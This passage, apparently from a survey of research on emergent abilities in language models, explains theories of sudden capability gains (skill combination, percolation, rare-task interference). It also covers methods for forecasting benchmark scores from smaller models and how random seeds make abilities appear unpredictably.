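| 3 | 95% | 80% | 30% | 23% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 85% |

The second model solves only 4% of the problems, although it understands most of the questions and recalls the formula half the time. The total score stays low until arithmetic, the weakest part, improves. As with the p^L formula for long answers, multiplying probabilities makes the score rise late, but here the parts are different skills and a tester can measure each one separately. Those measurements would show that arithmetic was holding back the second and third models, but not when arithmetic would improve. In this example, most of that improvement comes suddenly between the last two models.

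Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask how quickly combinations of skills should improve as models grow. They take the scaling laws as given and base their argument on excess loss, the part of the loss above the entropy of the text. In the Chinchilla formula, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves this excess, even though the total loss barely changes.

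They argue that failures of understanding add to a model's excess loss. For example, if a sentence is about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, a person knows that "they" means the councillors. A model that gives both readings a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on the question of who feared violence, and all of it is excess. A model with little excess loss can't make many mistakes like this.

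Arora and Goyal then imagine that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood it. They assume that the model's loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss. From these assumptions they prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Intuitively, if a model misunderstands only a small share of texts, and texts combine skills at random, most combinations must appear mainly in texts it understands.

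This is consistent with the table above because halving the error rate on each part makes up for doubling the number of parts. Five parts all succeed 59% of the time if each succeeds 90% of the time, and ten parts all succeed 60% of the time if each succeeds 95% of the time.

Training data could not contain every combination of skills, because 10,000 basic skills form more than 400 trillion possible sets of four, and Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If a model is competent at even a tenth of these sets, it must handle many that it never saw in training. The theory helps explain why large models can do things that nobody put in the training data, and why many abilities tend to improve together. It does not explain sudden jumps, and Arora and Goyal think that most abilities improve gradually, so they prefer the term "slow emergence". Their result is a mathematical argument about idealised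 text, and it cannot be used to predict the scale at which a particular ability will appear.

### Percolation

A different account of how skills combine does produce an exact threshold. In this account, each skill is a dot, and a line joins two dots when the model can use those skills together. If the lines are few and random, the dots form small separate clusters. Once the dots average more than one line each, a giant cluster appears and quickly takes in most of the others. Physicists call this kind of transition percolation, after the way water flows through a porous material once enough of its holes connect.

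*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies this mathematics to language models. In its account, a model can do a task if there is a path between every pair of the skills involved, which is certain to be the case when all of them lie in the giant cluster. For a large random network in which each dot has *d* lines on average, the share *g* of dots in that cluster satisfies

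g = 1 − e^(−dg)

The chance that four randomly chosen skills all belong to it is about g⁴.

| Average lines per skill | Share of skills in the giant cluster | Chance that four skills all belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

At an average of 0.9 lines per skill, every cluster contains only a negligible share of a very large network. The change at one line per skill is abrupt, but anyone who knew the average could predict it. Predicting such a change in a real model would require knowing what its skills are, how many of them it can combine, and how that number grows with training.

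The account also allows for gradual improvement. If a benchmark mixes tasks that need skills at different levels of difficulty, each level can reach its threshold at a different scale. The benchmark score averages these abrupt curves, so it can rise much more smoothly than the skills behind it. But the account is a mathematical model, and a sudden rise in a real benchmark score isn't evidence for it in particular, because several of the other mechanisms would also produce a sudden rise.

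### Rare tasks and interference

These accounts leave open whether a small model could learn the same things as a large one if it trained for longer. The Chinchilla formula suggests that sometimes it could not, because more data does not reduce the part of the loss due to a model's limited size. With the refitted constants, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters would not reach Chinchilla's loss even with infinite data.

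Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) begin *Why Larger Models Learn More* with an argument of this kind. The exponents they quote for Chinchilla differ from the published ones, but the argument requires only that limited model size add some loss that more data can't remove. They caution that power laws may not hold indefinitely, and use the argument mainly to motivate asking what the small model never learns.

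Huang and colleagues argue that larger networks are needed to learn rare and complicated tasks. In their toy setting, a network learns 32 tasks at once, each made up of features of decreasing importance. They prove that the best network of width *N*, which has room for *N* features, keeps those with the highest utility, defined as the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance.

For example, suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05, and the fifth feature of the common task has 0.04. A network of width four therefore learns nothing about the rare task, although it has more than enough room for that task's main feature. A network of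 width five begins to learn the rare task. If the rare task made up only 2.5% of the data, the network would need a width of seven.

The researchers could calculate this threshold before training, and the toy networks' losses matched the predictions. Training the small networks up to ten times longer did not help. This explanation differs from Wei and colleagues' suggestion that a problem with many steps may need a network with many layers. Here the small network could represent a solution to the rare task, but the other tasks in the data use up its capacity.

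Huang and colleagues also describe how this happens during training. A small network learns a little from examples of a rare task, but the common tasks then change the same weights, and the network loses what it learned before the next rare examples arrive. A larger network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely. Those tasks then cause only weak updates, so the network keeps what it learned from the rare examples and adds to it.

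To test this outside the toy setting, the researchers trained OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks into this text: comparing imaginary quantities, each represented by an arbitrary token, and adding them modulo a fixed number. They controlled how often the tasks appeared, down to one example in every ten batches of training data. The larger models learned much rarer tasks than the smaller ones, and they solved examples held out from training. On the addition task, only larger models that saw it relatively often showed grokking.

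Models also did worse when the same total number of examples arrived in groups separated by long gaps, as expected if they forget between groups. The researchers then compared the update that would most improve the comparison task with the updates that ordinary text produced in the same neurons. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million parameters, so ordinary text kept changing the relevant neurons. In the model with a billion parameters, the similarity was almost exactly 0, with a spread of 0.02.

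This is the most direct evidence so far on why an ability needs a model of a certain size, because the researchers varied model size and task frequency separately in models trained on real text. However, the tasks were artificial, with only three tokens each, and the largest model was small by 2026 standards. Huang and colleagues see their account as complementing others, such as limits on what a small network can represent.

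If Huang and colleagues are right, an ability does not appear at a fixed number of parameters, because the threshold also depends on how common the task is in the training data and what else competes with it. This fits the 2022 finding that PaLM beat chance on some tasks where larger models with different training data did not. It also suggests that adding more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. Forecasting an ability at a natural task this way would require knowing the task's frequency and complexity. Huang and colleagues inserted artificial tasks because a natural one can appear in many forms, which makes its frequency hard to measure. They left complexity out of the language-model experiments because it is hard even to define.

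## 2024: forecasting task scores from smaller models

Developers could not use any of these explanations to predict a model's score before training it. In 2024, several groups made such predictions by extrapolating from the results of smaller models, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4's coding. Most of these groups worked on tests where small models do little better than guessing.

### From compute to loss to score

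The most direct approach is to fit a single curve from scale to accuracy, but it works badly. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that these forecasts missed by more than 30 percentage points on average across eight multiple-choice tests. Small models' accuracy often barely changes with size, which leaves little to extrapolate from.

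Their loss on the correct answers does change, so forecasters use it as an intermediate step. They train several small models, measure each one's loss on the text of the correct answers, and extend that trend to the planned model. Then they plot the small models' scores against their losses and fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

*L* is the loss on the correct answers, and *b* is the score from guessing. The highest possible score is *a* + *b*. The score is halfway between *b* and *a* + *b* when the loss is *L₀*, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. A weak model has a high loss and a score near *b*. As the loss falls past *L₀*, the score climbs quickly and then levels off.

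In this invented example, a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above its floor of 0.50 by a fifth. The S-curve for accuracy runs from 25% to 100%, with *k* = 20 and *L₀* = 0.90.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss on the correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 1.30 | 25% |
| 10²¹ (measured) | 1.14 | 26% |
| 10²² (measured) | 1.01 | 32% |
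| 10²³ (forecast) | 0.91 | 59% |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 0.83 | 86% |

At 10²³ FLOP the model is on the steepest part of the curve, where the score changes by *ak*/4, or 375 percentage points, per unit of loss. If the real loss is 0.03 higher than forecast, an error of about 3%, the score is 48% instead of 59%. If it is 0.03 lower, the score is 70%. The same error at 10²⁰ FLOP would make no visible difference to the score.

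The S-curve may also be wrong. Near chance, a score on 1,000 questions typically varies by about 1.4 points through luck. If the model trained with 10²¹ FLOP had scored one point higher, a curve drawn through the last two measurements, with the same top and bottom, would be less steep and would forecast 63% at 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 86%, even with a perfect forecast of the loss.

Loss forecasts also have sampling errors. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) later found that curves fitted to separate samples of small training runs agreed near the data but diverged when extended beyond it.

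### Llama 3 and the model ladder

Before training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, Meta used the two-step method to forecast its score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. It used the best model at each budget to fit a straight line relating compute to the loss on correct answers. Training the large model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the biggest of those budgets, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

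The second step, which converts loss to score, required less extrapolation. Meta fitted the S-curve to both the small models and its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters and took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. This step therefore extrapolated to only about 45 times the compute of the strongest model in the fit. A developer without an older family of strong models would know much less about the upper part of the curve. Meta also showed the forecast for only one benchmark, which is too few to tell how often the method fails.

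Bhagia and colleagues tested it on more benchmarks, using 16 small models that they call a ladder. They trained four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four amounts of text each, from the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter up to ten times that. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of its two targets, OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Those targets took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder.

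For the first step, Bhagia and colleagues fitted a formula of the Chinchilla form to the loss on the correct answers. For the second, they fitted a curve relating that loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 snapshots saved during the small models' training. They added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy because some small models did too poorly for their results to determine the curve.

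The table gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages of the actual values. The middle column shows the S-curve's error when the researchers used the model's real loss.

| Test | Error in forecast loss | Error of the S-curve alone | Error in forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
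| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The errors from the two steps partly cancelled out on Social IQa but added up on ARC-Challenge. The final forecasts were off by about 4 percentage points on average for each target model.

The ladder's forecast was least accurate on ARC-Challenge, the benchmark on which Meta's forecast did well. When the researchers replaced the loss on the answers with the loss on general web text, the forecast's error fell from 16.9% to 1.4%. They suspect that the web text happened to resemble the test, and they warn that this substitute may fail elsewhere. They also compared such options by their errors on the target models, so a forecaster who had not yet trained those models would not have known which option to choose.

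Fluctuations in the loss on a test gave some advance warning of a bad forecast. The researchers measured these fluctuations over the last ten snapshots of the largest ladder model. On tests where the loss fluctuated more, the S-curve tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten tests. Two of these, BoolQ and WinoGrande, were so noisy that the researchers left them out of the main results. Short tests, such as OpenBookQA with only 500 questions, are also less reliable.

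The ladder's good result on MMLU does not show that it could have forecast the well-known jump on that test. Testers usually show a model the options labelled A to D and ask for a letter. Bhagia and colleagues instead measured the model's loss on the text of each option separately and counted the option with the lowest loss as its answer. They chose this format because models can't answer with a letter until they have several billion parameters, more than any model in the ladder had. They left forecasts for the letter format mostly to future work.

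### Averages and single tests

Forecasts of an average over many tests can be far more accurate than forecasts for the tests themselves. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three collections of web text. They forecast the average share of wrong answers over 17 tests from the loss *L* on general web text:

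average error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants *ε*, *k* and *γ* come from fitting the curve to small models. As the loss falls, the second term grows and the average error shrinks. The forecasts were for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and used about a twentieth of its compute. The table shows how far off the forecasts were, relative to the actual share of wrong answers.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
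|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

Forecasts that are too high on some tests probably offset others that are too low. An accurate forecast of the average therefore gives little reassurance about any one dangerous ability. If a model scored 34 points higher than expected on one of the 17 tests and exactly as expected on the rest, the average would be only 2 points higher than expected.

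The average score is also less predictable than the smallest errors suggest. When Gadre and colleagues excluded the largest of their small models, with 1.4 billion parameters, from the fit from loss to score, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. For another target, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the error was 3.6%. They predicted loss more accurately, to within 0.7% for both targets, using a three-hundredth of the compute.

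The 17 tests included only those on which a model with just 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance. This filters out noise, but also the tests on which an ability might appear suddenly. How predictable a test seems also depends on the method. HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, was the least accurately predicted of the four single tests here but one of the most accurately predicted by the ladder. The two papers define error differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

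### Probability on the wrong options

The two-step method assumes that a given loss on the correct answers always corresponds to about the same score. This assumption can fail on a multiple-choice test. Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.30, which is a loss of 1.20. The first model gives the wrong options 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it answers correctly. The second gives them 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10, so it answers incorrectly.

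Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model's score on multiple-choice questions depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A forecaster therefore has to know how both will change with scale. As a model learns what a plausible answer looks like, the probabilities of all the options can rise together without changing its choice, as in the BIG-bench results of 2022.

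Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that accounts for the wrong answer options. It improved the forecasts for Social IQa and ARC-Easy but raised the error on MMLU from 1.3% to 18.3%. The simpler loss, which ignores the wrong options, works when the relation between right and wrong options stays stable from small models to large ones, but nobody can confirm that before training the large model.

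### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues measured scale by pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained three models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave each model 12 tests at regular intervals during training. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve for each test. A small model trained for a long time therefore scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. Another 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch, followed the same curves.

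On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold was the same for exam questions with fixed options and for problems that require a written solution. Du and colleagues suggest that these four tests behaved differently because they are harder. RACE, one of the eight, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions, but it supplies the passage that contains the answer.

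They proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If the amount of training text is fixed and the loss follows L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^α, a loss threshold *η* corresponds to a model size of

N = N₀ / (η − E)^(1/α)

A developer who knew the threshold could use this formula to calculate how large a model must be to reach it. The answer is sensitive to the floor *E*, which is hard to measure. For example, with invented values of 2.2 for the threshold, 1.7 for the floor and 0.3 for *α*, raising the floor by 0.05 makes the required model about 40% larger.

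Finding the threshold requires training a model past it, but the model can be small if it is trained on a lot of text. The value of 2.2 depends on the tokenizer and text used, as do the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026.

Lourie and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that models with equal loss have equal ability, even when their sizes and designs differ, as long as they were trained on the same data. This may still fail for rare skills, which barely affect the overall loss. The 12 tests could not show this because they measure widely used knowledge and reasoning.

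### Forecasts from public models

Training even a series of small models is too expensive for many researchers, but by 2024 they could test dozens of public ones. A common measure of scale is hard to find for these models, because some families perform much better than others with the same compute. Owen (2024) had fitted S-curves relating compute to benchmark scores across several families despite these differences. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with a measure based on the models' own scores.

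They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sums that capture most of the variation in a table of numbers, reduced the eight scores to three. The first resembles a general average and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models. The second emphasises mathematics and code, the third mainly code, and together the three account for about 97%. The formula for a new task is

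ln(score / (1 − score)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

*S₁*, *S₂* and *S₃* are a model's values on the three dimensions, and the fit sets the other constants. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which makes the score follow an S-curve. Within each family, the three values rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so they can serve as a measure of scale.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, and forecast the scores of the other 30. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both on the 2022 list of emergent abilities. The formula forecast the stronger models' scores accurately, and much better than a curve based on compute did. With so many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves.

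For two other tasks, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the researchers had to cut the compute limit by three quarters because too many of the weaker models were already almost perfect. Four years earlier, GPT-3 had needed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to get 80% of three-digit additions right.

"Observational Scaling Laws" also guarded against hindsight by publishing its fitted formulas in May 2024 and checking them in September on 20 newer models. These included Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 450 times as much compute as the limit for models used to fit the formulas. The forecasts remained accurate. In a separate test on agent tasks, where a model takes many actions in sequence, the paper forecast GPT-4's results from those of weaker models.

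Unlike OpenAI's and Meta's forecasts, these required a model that already existed, because Ruan and colleagues needed Llama 3.1's scores on the standard benchmarks to forecast its score on a new task. Forecasting an untrained model's score would mean first predicting its three values from compute, which adds another source of error. The method is therefore better at showing that an ability can be predicted from other abilities than at showing when it will appear.

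Curves across public models may also shift over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted S-curves to the best scores developers had reached at each level of compute, then checked them against newer models. The curves stayed largely accurate on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics newer models kept outscoring older ones with the same compute.

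### Bringing the jump forward by finetuning

Forecasting is hardest when every available model scores at chance on a task. To get information from such models, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, finetuned them on examples of the task. Scores began to rise in models that were still too weak to do the task with only a few examples in the prompt. With more finetuning examples, scores began to rise in even weaker models.

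For each amount of finetuning data, they described the scores with a flat line that turns upward at a certain pretraining loss, the emergence point. They then fitted a formula for how that point moves with the number of examples *D*:

E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C

Here *E* is the loss at the emergence point, not the floor in the Chinchilla formula. To estimate where scores would begin to rise without finetuning, the researchers reduced *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. In an invented example, scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.20 after finetuning on 10,000 examples and at 2.10 after finetuning on 1,000. If each further tenfold reduction lowers the emergence point by another 0.10, a model with ten examples in its prompt should begin to succeed at a loss of 1.90.

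The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used many snapshots from training, each with its own pretraining loss, so they did not need to train new models from scratch. They chose four benchmarks whose emergence points they could check: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. All four estimates came within 0.1 of the true loss, and several were much closer. In some cases the method worked with models that had used only a quarter of the compute needed to reach the emergence point.

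That is much shorter than Meta's 3,800-fold extrapolation, but Meta could measure a falling loss on the correct answers and had stronger models to guide its S-curve. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also matter a great deal, because with Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes almost three times as much compute. Snell and colleagues therefore also estimate a probability for each possible emergence point. For MMLU and GSM8K, the probability peaked near the true point but had a fairly long tail.

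Finetuning is useful for safety testing even without the extrapolation. If a model learns a dangerous task from a few hundred examples, its developer knows that anyone able to finetune the model could make it do the task, and that a somewhat stronger model may do it without finetuning. However, someone has to produce those examples. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues finetuned on its test questions and measured the results on a separate set.

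### What forecasters need beforehand

All these methods require a task that someone has already identified and can score. The two-step method needs questions with known answers to measure the loss, and Ruan and colleagues' formula needs existing models' scores on the task. Finetuning also requires training examples. A developer worried about software exploits can write a test for them and track the scores from one model to the next. But the methods can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test, such as those AI Dungeon players found by experimenting.

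Forecasters also have to assume that the large model will differ from the small ones mainly in scale. Gadre and colleagues found that their loss forecasts often failed on program code for models trained on C4, a collection of English web text. The two-step forecasts apply to models that have only been pretrained, whereas the public uses models that have also had post-training. Ruan and colleagues showed that their formula could forecast the benefit of step-by-step reasoning prompts, but they had data on models using those prompts, and forecasters would have no such data for a new post-training method.

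The published errors probably understate how often forecasts would fail on a task chosen for its importance. Gadre and colleagues left out tests that were too hard for small models, and Bhagia and colleagues left out noisy tests and the letter format. Someone monitoring a dangerous ability can't drop it just because it is hard to predict. A 2025 study cited by Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

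## 2025–2026: identical training setups that learn different abilities

Experiments since 2025 have found abilities that one model learns and another does not, even when their training differs only in the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random starting values of a model's parameters and the random order of its training text. Forecasts from smaller models usually rely on one training run for each size, as the charts of 2022 did, so they can't show how much a model's abilities depend on the seed.

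### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition and counting, varying the number of layers and their width separately. For addition, they used 200 seeds at each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits, so they had to apply the method to longer numbers than they had seen. For counting from one number up to another, they used 250 seeds, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. Each run took at most about six hours on a single chip, which made so many repetitions practical.

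At many sizes the scores formed two groups, one high and one low. On addition, the smallest models all failed. Successful runs first appeared, suddenly, when the researchers went from two layers to three, or from one attention head per layer to two. They suggest that this is the minimum capacity the task requires. On counting, one-layer models failed at every width, although they were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on.

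Above the minimum model size for learning addition, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually. The most common score stayed low at first, then jumped at the size where success became more likely than failure. A researcher with one run per size would probably place the threshold there, although smaller models could already learn the task.

### How one run per size produces a jump

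Suppose that each model either learns a task completely or scores zero, and that 10% of small models and 80% of large ones learn it. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) of seeing the score jump from 0% to 100%. Otherwise, both models fail (18%), both succeed (8%), or only the small one succeeds (2%). Averaged over many runs, the score rises only from 10% to 80%.

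If two more sizes in between have 30% and 60% chances of success, laboratories that train one model at each of the four sizes can get quite different results.

| Result of one run at each of four sizes | Chance |
|---|---|
| Clean jump at the second size | 13% |
| Clean jump at the third size | 30% |
| Clean jump at the fourth size | 20% |
| A larger model fails after a smaller one succeeded | 30% |
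| All four fail | 5% |
| All four succeed | 1% |

Nearly two thirds of such series show a clean jump, but the scale at which it occurs varies between series. Some of the differences between model families in the 2022 catalogue could have arisen this way, though nobody can check without repeating the runs.

Zhao and colleagues found the same variety in their counting results. When they plotted each seed's scores against model size, the curve for seed 93 jumped, while the curve for seed 205 rose almost in a straight line. They chose these two as the most extreme of 250 curves. The same seed number also produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

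Chance can make a larger model look worse. As the researchers widened their four-layer counting networks, the average score fell over part of the range and then recovered. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving throughout. OpenAI's earlier models showed a similar reversal on the betting task Hindsight Neglect, but it's impossible to tell from single runs whether chance contributed.

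The 2023 metric argument does not explain the two groups. Zhao and colleagues rescored the models by their loss and by the lowest probability each model gave to any token of the correct answer. The groups remained, although the failed counting runs were more spread out than the failed addition runs.

### Grammar and multiple-choice questions

The same team trained 80 models per setting to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule requires finding the main verb. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, and the researchers varied how many of the other sentences favoured the correct rule.

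When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Adding three more layers made each model more consistent but made results vary more between runs. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had settled on the wrong rule.

This experiment also shows that averages don't always change smoothly. When the share of helpful sentences reached 10%, the average over all 80 runs rose from near zero to about 80%. The addition results also had an abrupt step at the minimum capacity. Averaging over seeds removes only the jumps caused by luck, so a real threshold in size or data would remain.

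For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. Scores on MMLU again fell into clusters, but the overall training loss formed a single smooth group and didn't reveal the split. The setup is somewhat artificial because the randomness came from erasing part of a finished model. The researchers also attribute sudden gains on MMLU largely to learning the answer format rather than the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

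### Attention patterns in Pythia

Neither experiment followed language models through ordinary pretraining from scratch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) had made this possible by training nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. That gave ten runs per size, each with its own starting weights, data order and 154 saved snapshots.

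Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, searched those snapshots for the point where each model first solved four simple tasks. In one, the model sees a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply the missing token. In the others, it has to repeat a word from earlier in the passage, continue a numbered list, or work out who receives something. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John go out and John gives a drink to someone, the answer is Mary.

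Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. In individual runs, even the probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring snapshots, usually about 2 billion training tokens apart.

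However, Baherwani and colleagues used only one prompt for each task. When they tried other strings, the same model learned to copy different strings at different times, and only seven of the ten largest models copied every string. A benchmark that averages hundreds of questions would therefore rise more gradually than their curves. Ten successes out of ten are also limited evidence of reliability, because a true success rate of 75% would produce them about 6% of the time.

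The jumps coincided with changes in attention patterns, which are how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token. Before the copying jump, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy, much like the two steps of an induction head.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers took a model from just before a jump and forced its heads to use the attention patterns of the next snapshot, leaving its weights unchanged. They tried every head individually and chose the 16 that helped most. Changing those 16 together recovered most of the improvement. Some gain was to be expected because they chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, but its size suggests that the rest of the network was nearly ready and the model mainly lacked the right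 attention patterns. The method requires the later snapshot, so it can't predict when a jump will come.

### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks for which they knew it. In one, the model reads 16 random bits and produces 16 new ones, each the parity of a fixed set of three input bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned to compute another output bit. Models trained with different random seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

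When the researchers then added a bonus to the model's attention scores for the correct input bits, the long flat stretches disappeared. With sets of eight bits instead of three, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000. Longer inputs made the search harder. On a second task, where each cell in a row changes according to its neighbours, models made no progress with rows of 512 cells without the same help.

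More attention heads also helped, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently. If one head has a chance *q* of finding it during training, the chance that at least one of *H* heads does is

1 − (1 − q)^H

If *q* were 5%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of success would be 34% with 8 heads, 56% with 16 and 81% with 32. This would explain how the success rate can climb steadily with size while each model either finds the pattern or misses it. The researchers did not test this hypothesis directly, and it is simpler than what happened in the Pythia models, where several heads had to learn complementary patterns.

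They also tried to use training data to change the odds of a model learning an ability. Before normal training, they briefly trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial text, such as strings of nested brackets. The models then learned to repeat words sooner, but did not consistently learn to continue lists sooner. The researchers call these results preliminary because they used only four seeds.

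Some changes are less erratic. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) could calculate when induction heads form using only the batch size and context length, and the timing varied little across three seeds. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that changing the seed typically shifted when models learned hard tasks by 300 to 3,600 steps, but that they still learned easy tasks early and hard ones late.

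### Forecasts as probabilities

For an ability that depends on the seed, even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability, such as a 60% chance that a model of a given size will learn the task. The share of successful runs may be easier to extrapolate than the score of any one run, because it can rise while most runs still fail. But measuring that share takes many runs. If the true rate is 10%, there is about a 35% chance that ten runs will all fail. Neither Zhao's team nor Baherwani's used success rates at small sizes to forecast the rate at a larger size they had not yet trained.

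A single large run can't show whether a forecast of 60% was right. A developer would have to make many such forecasts for different abilities and check whether about 60% of them came true.

Safety test results from one model therefore don't fully carry over to another trained in the same way. If a developer finds no dangerous skill in a model and then retrains it with a new seed, the second model could have the skill. In their revised paper, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao and colleagues conclude more generally that one model can't show what models of its size can do.

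### Whether the randomness shrinks with scale

Average scores vary much less between runs than these results might suggest. Van der Wal's team found only two clear outliers among their 50 runs, both 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked during training. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag and 1.75 on HumanEval, which has far fewer questions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models had average scores within half a point of one another.

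Models can have similar average scores and still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models that differed only in seed and found that their answers agreed at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-option question, two such models would give the same answer roughly 62% of the time.

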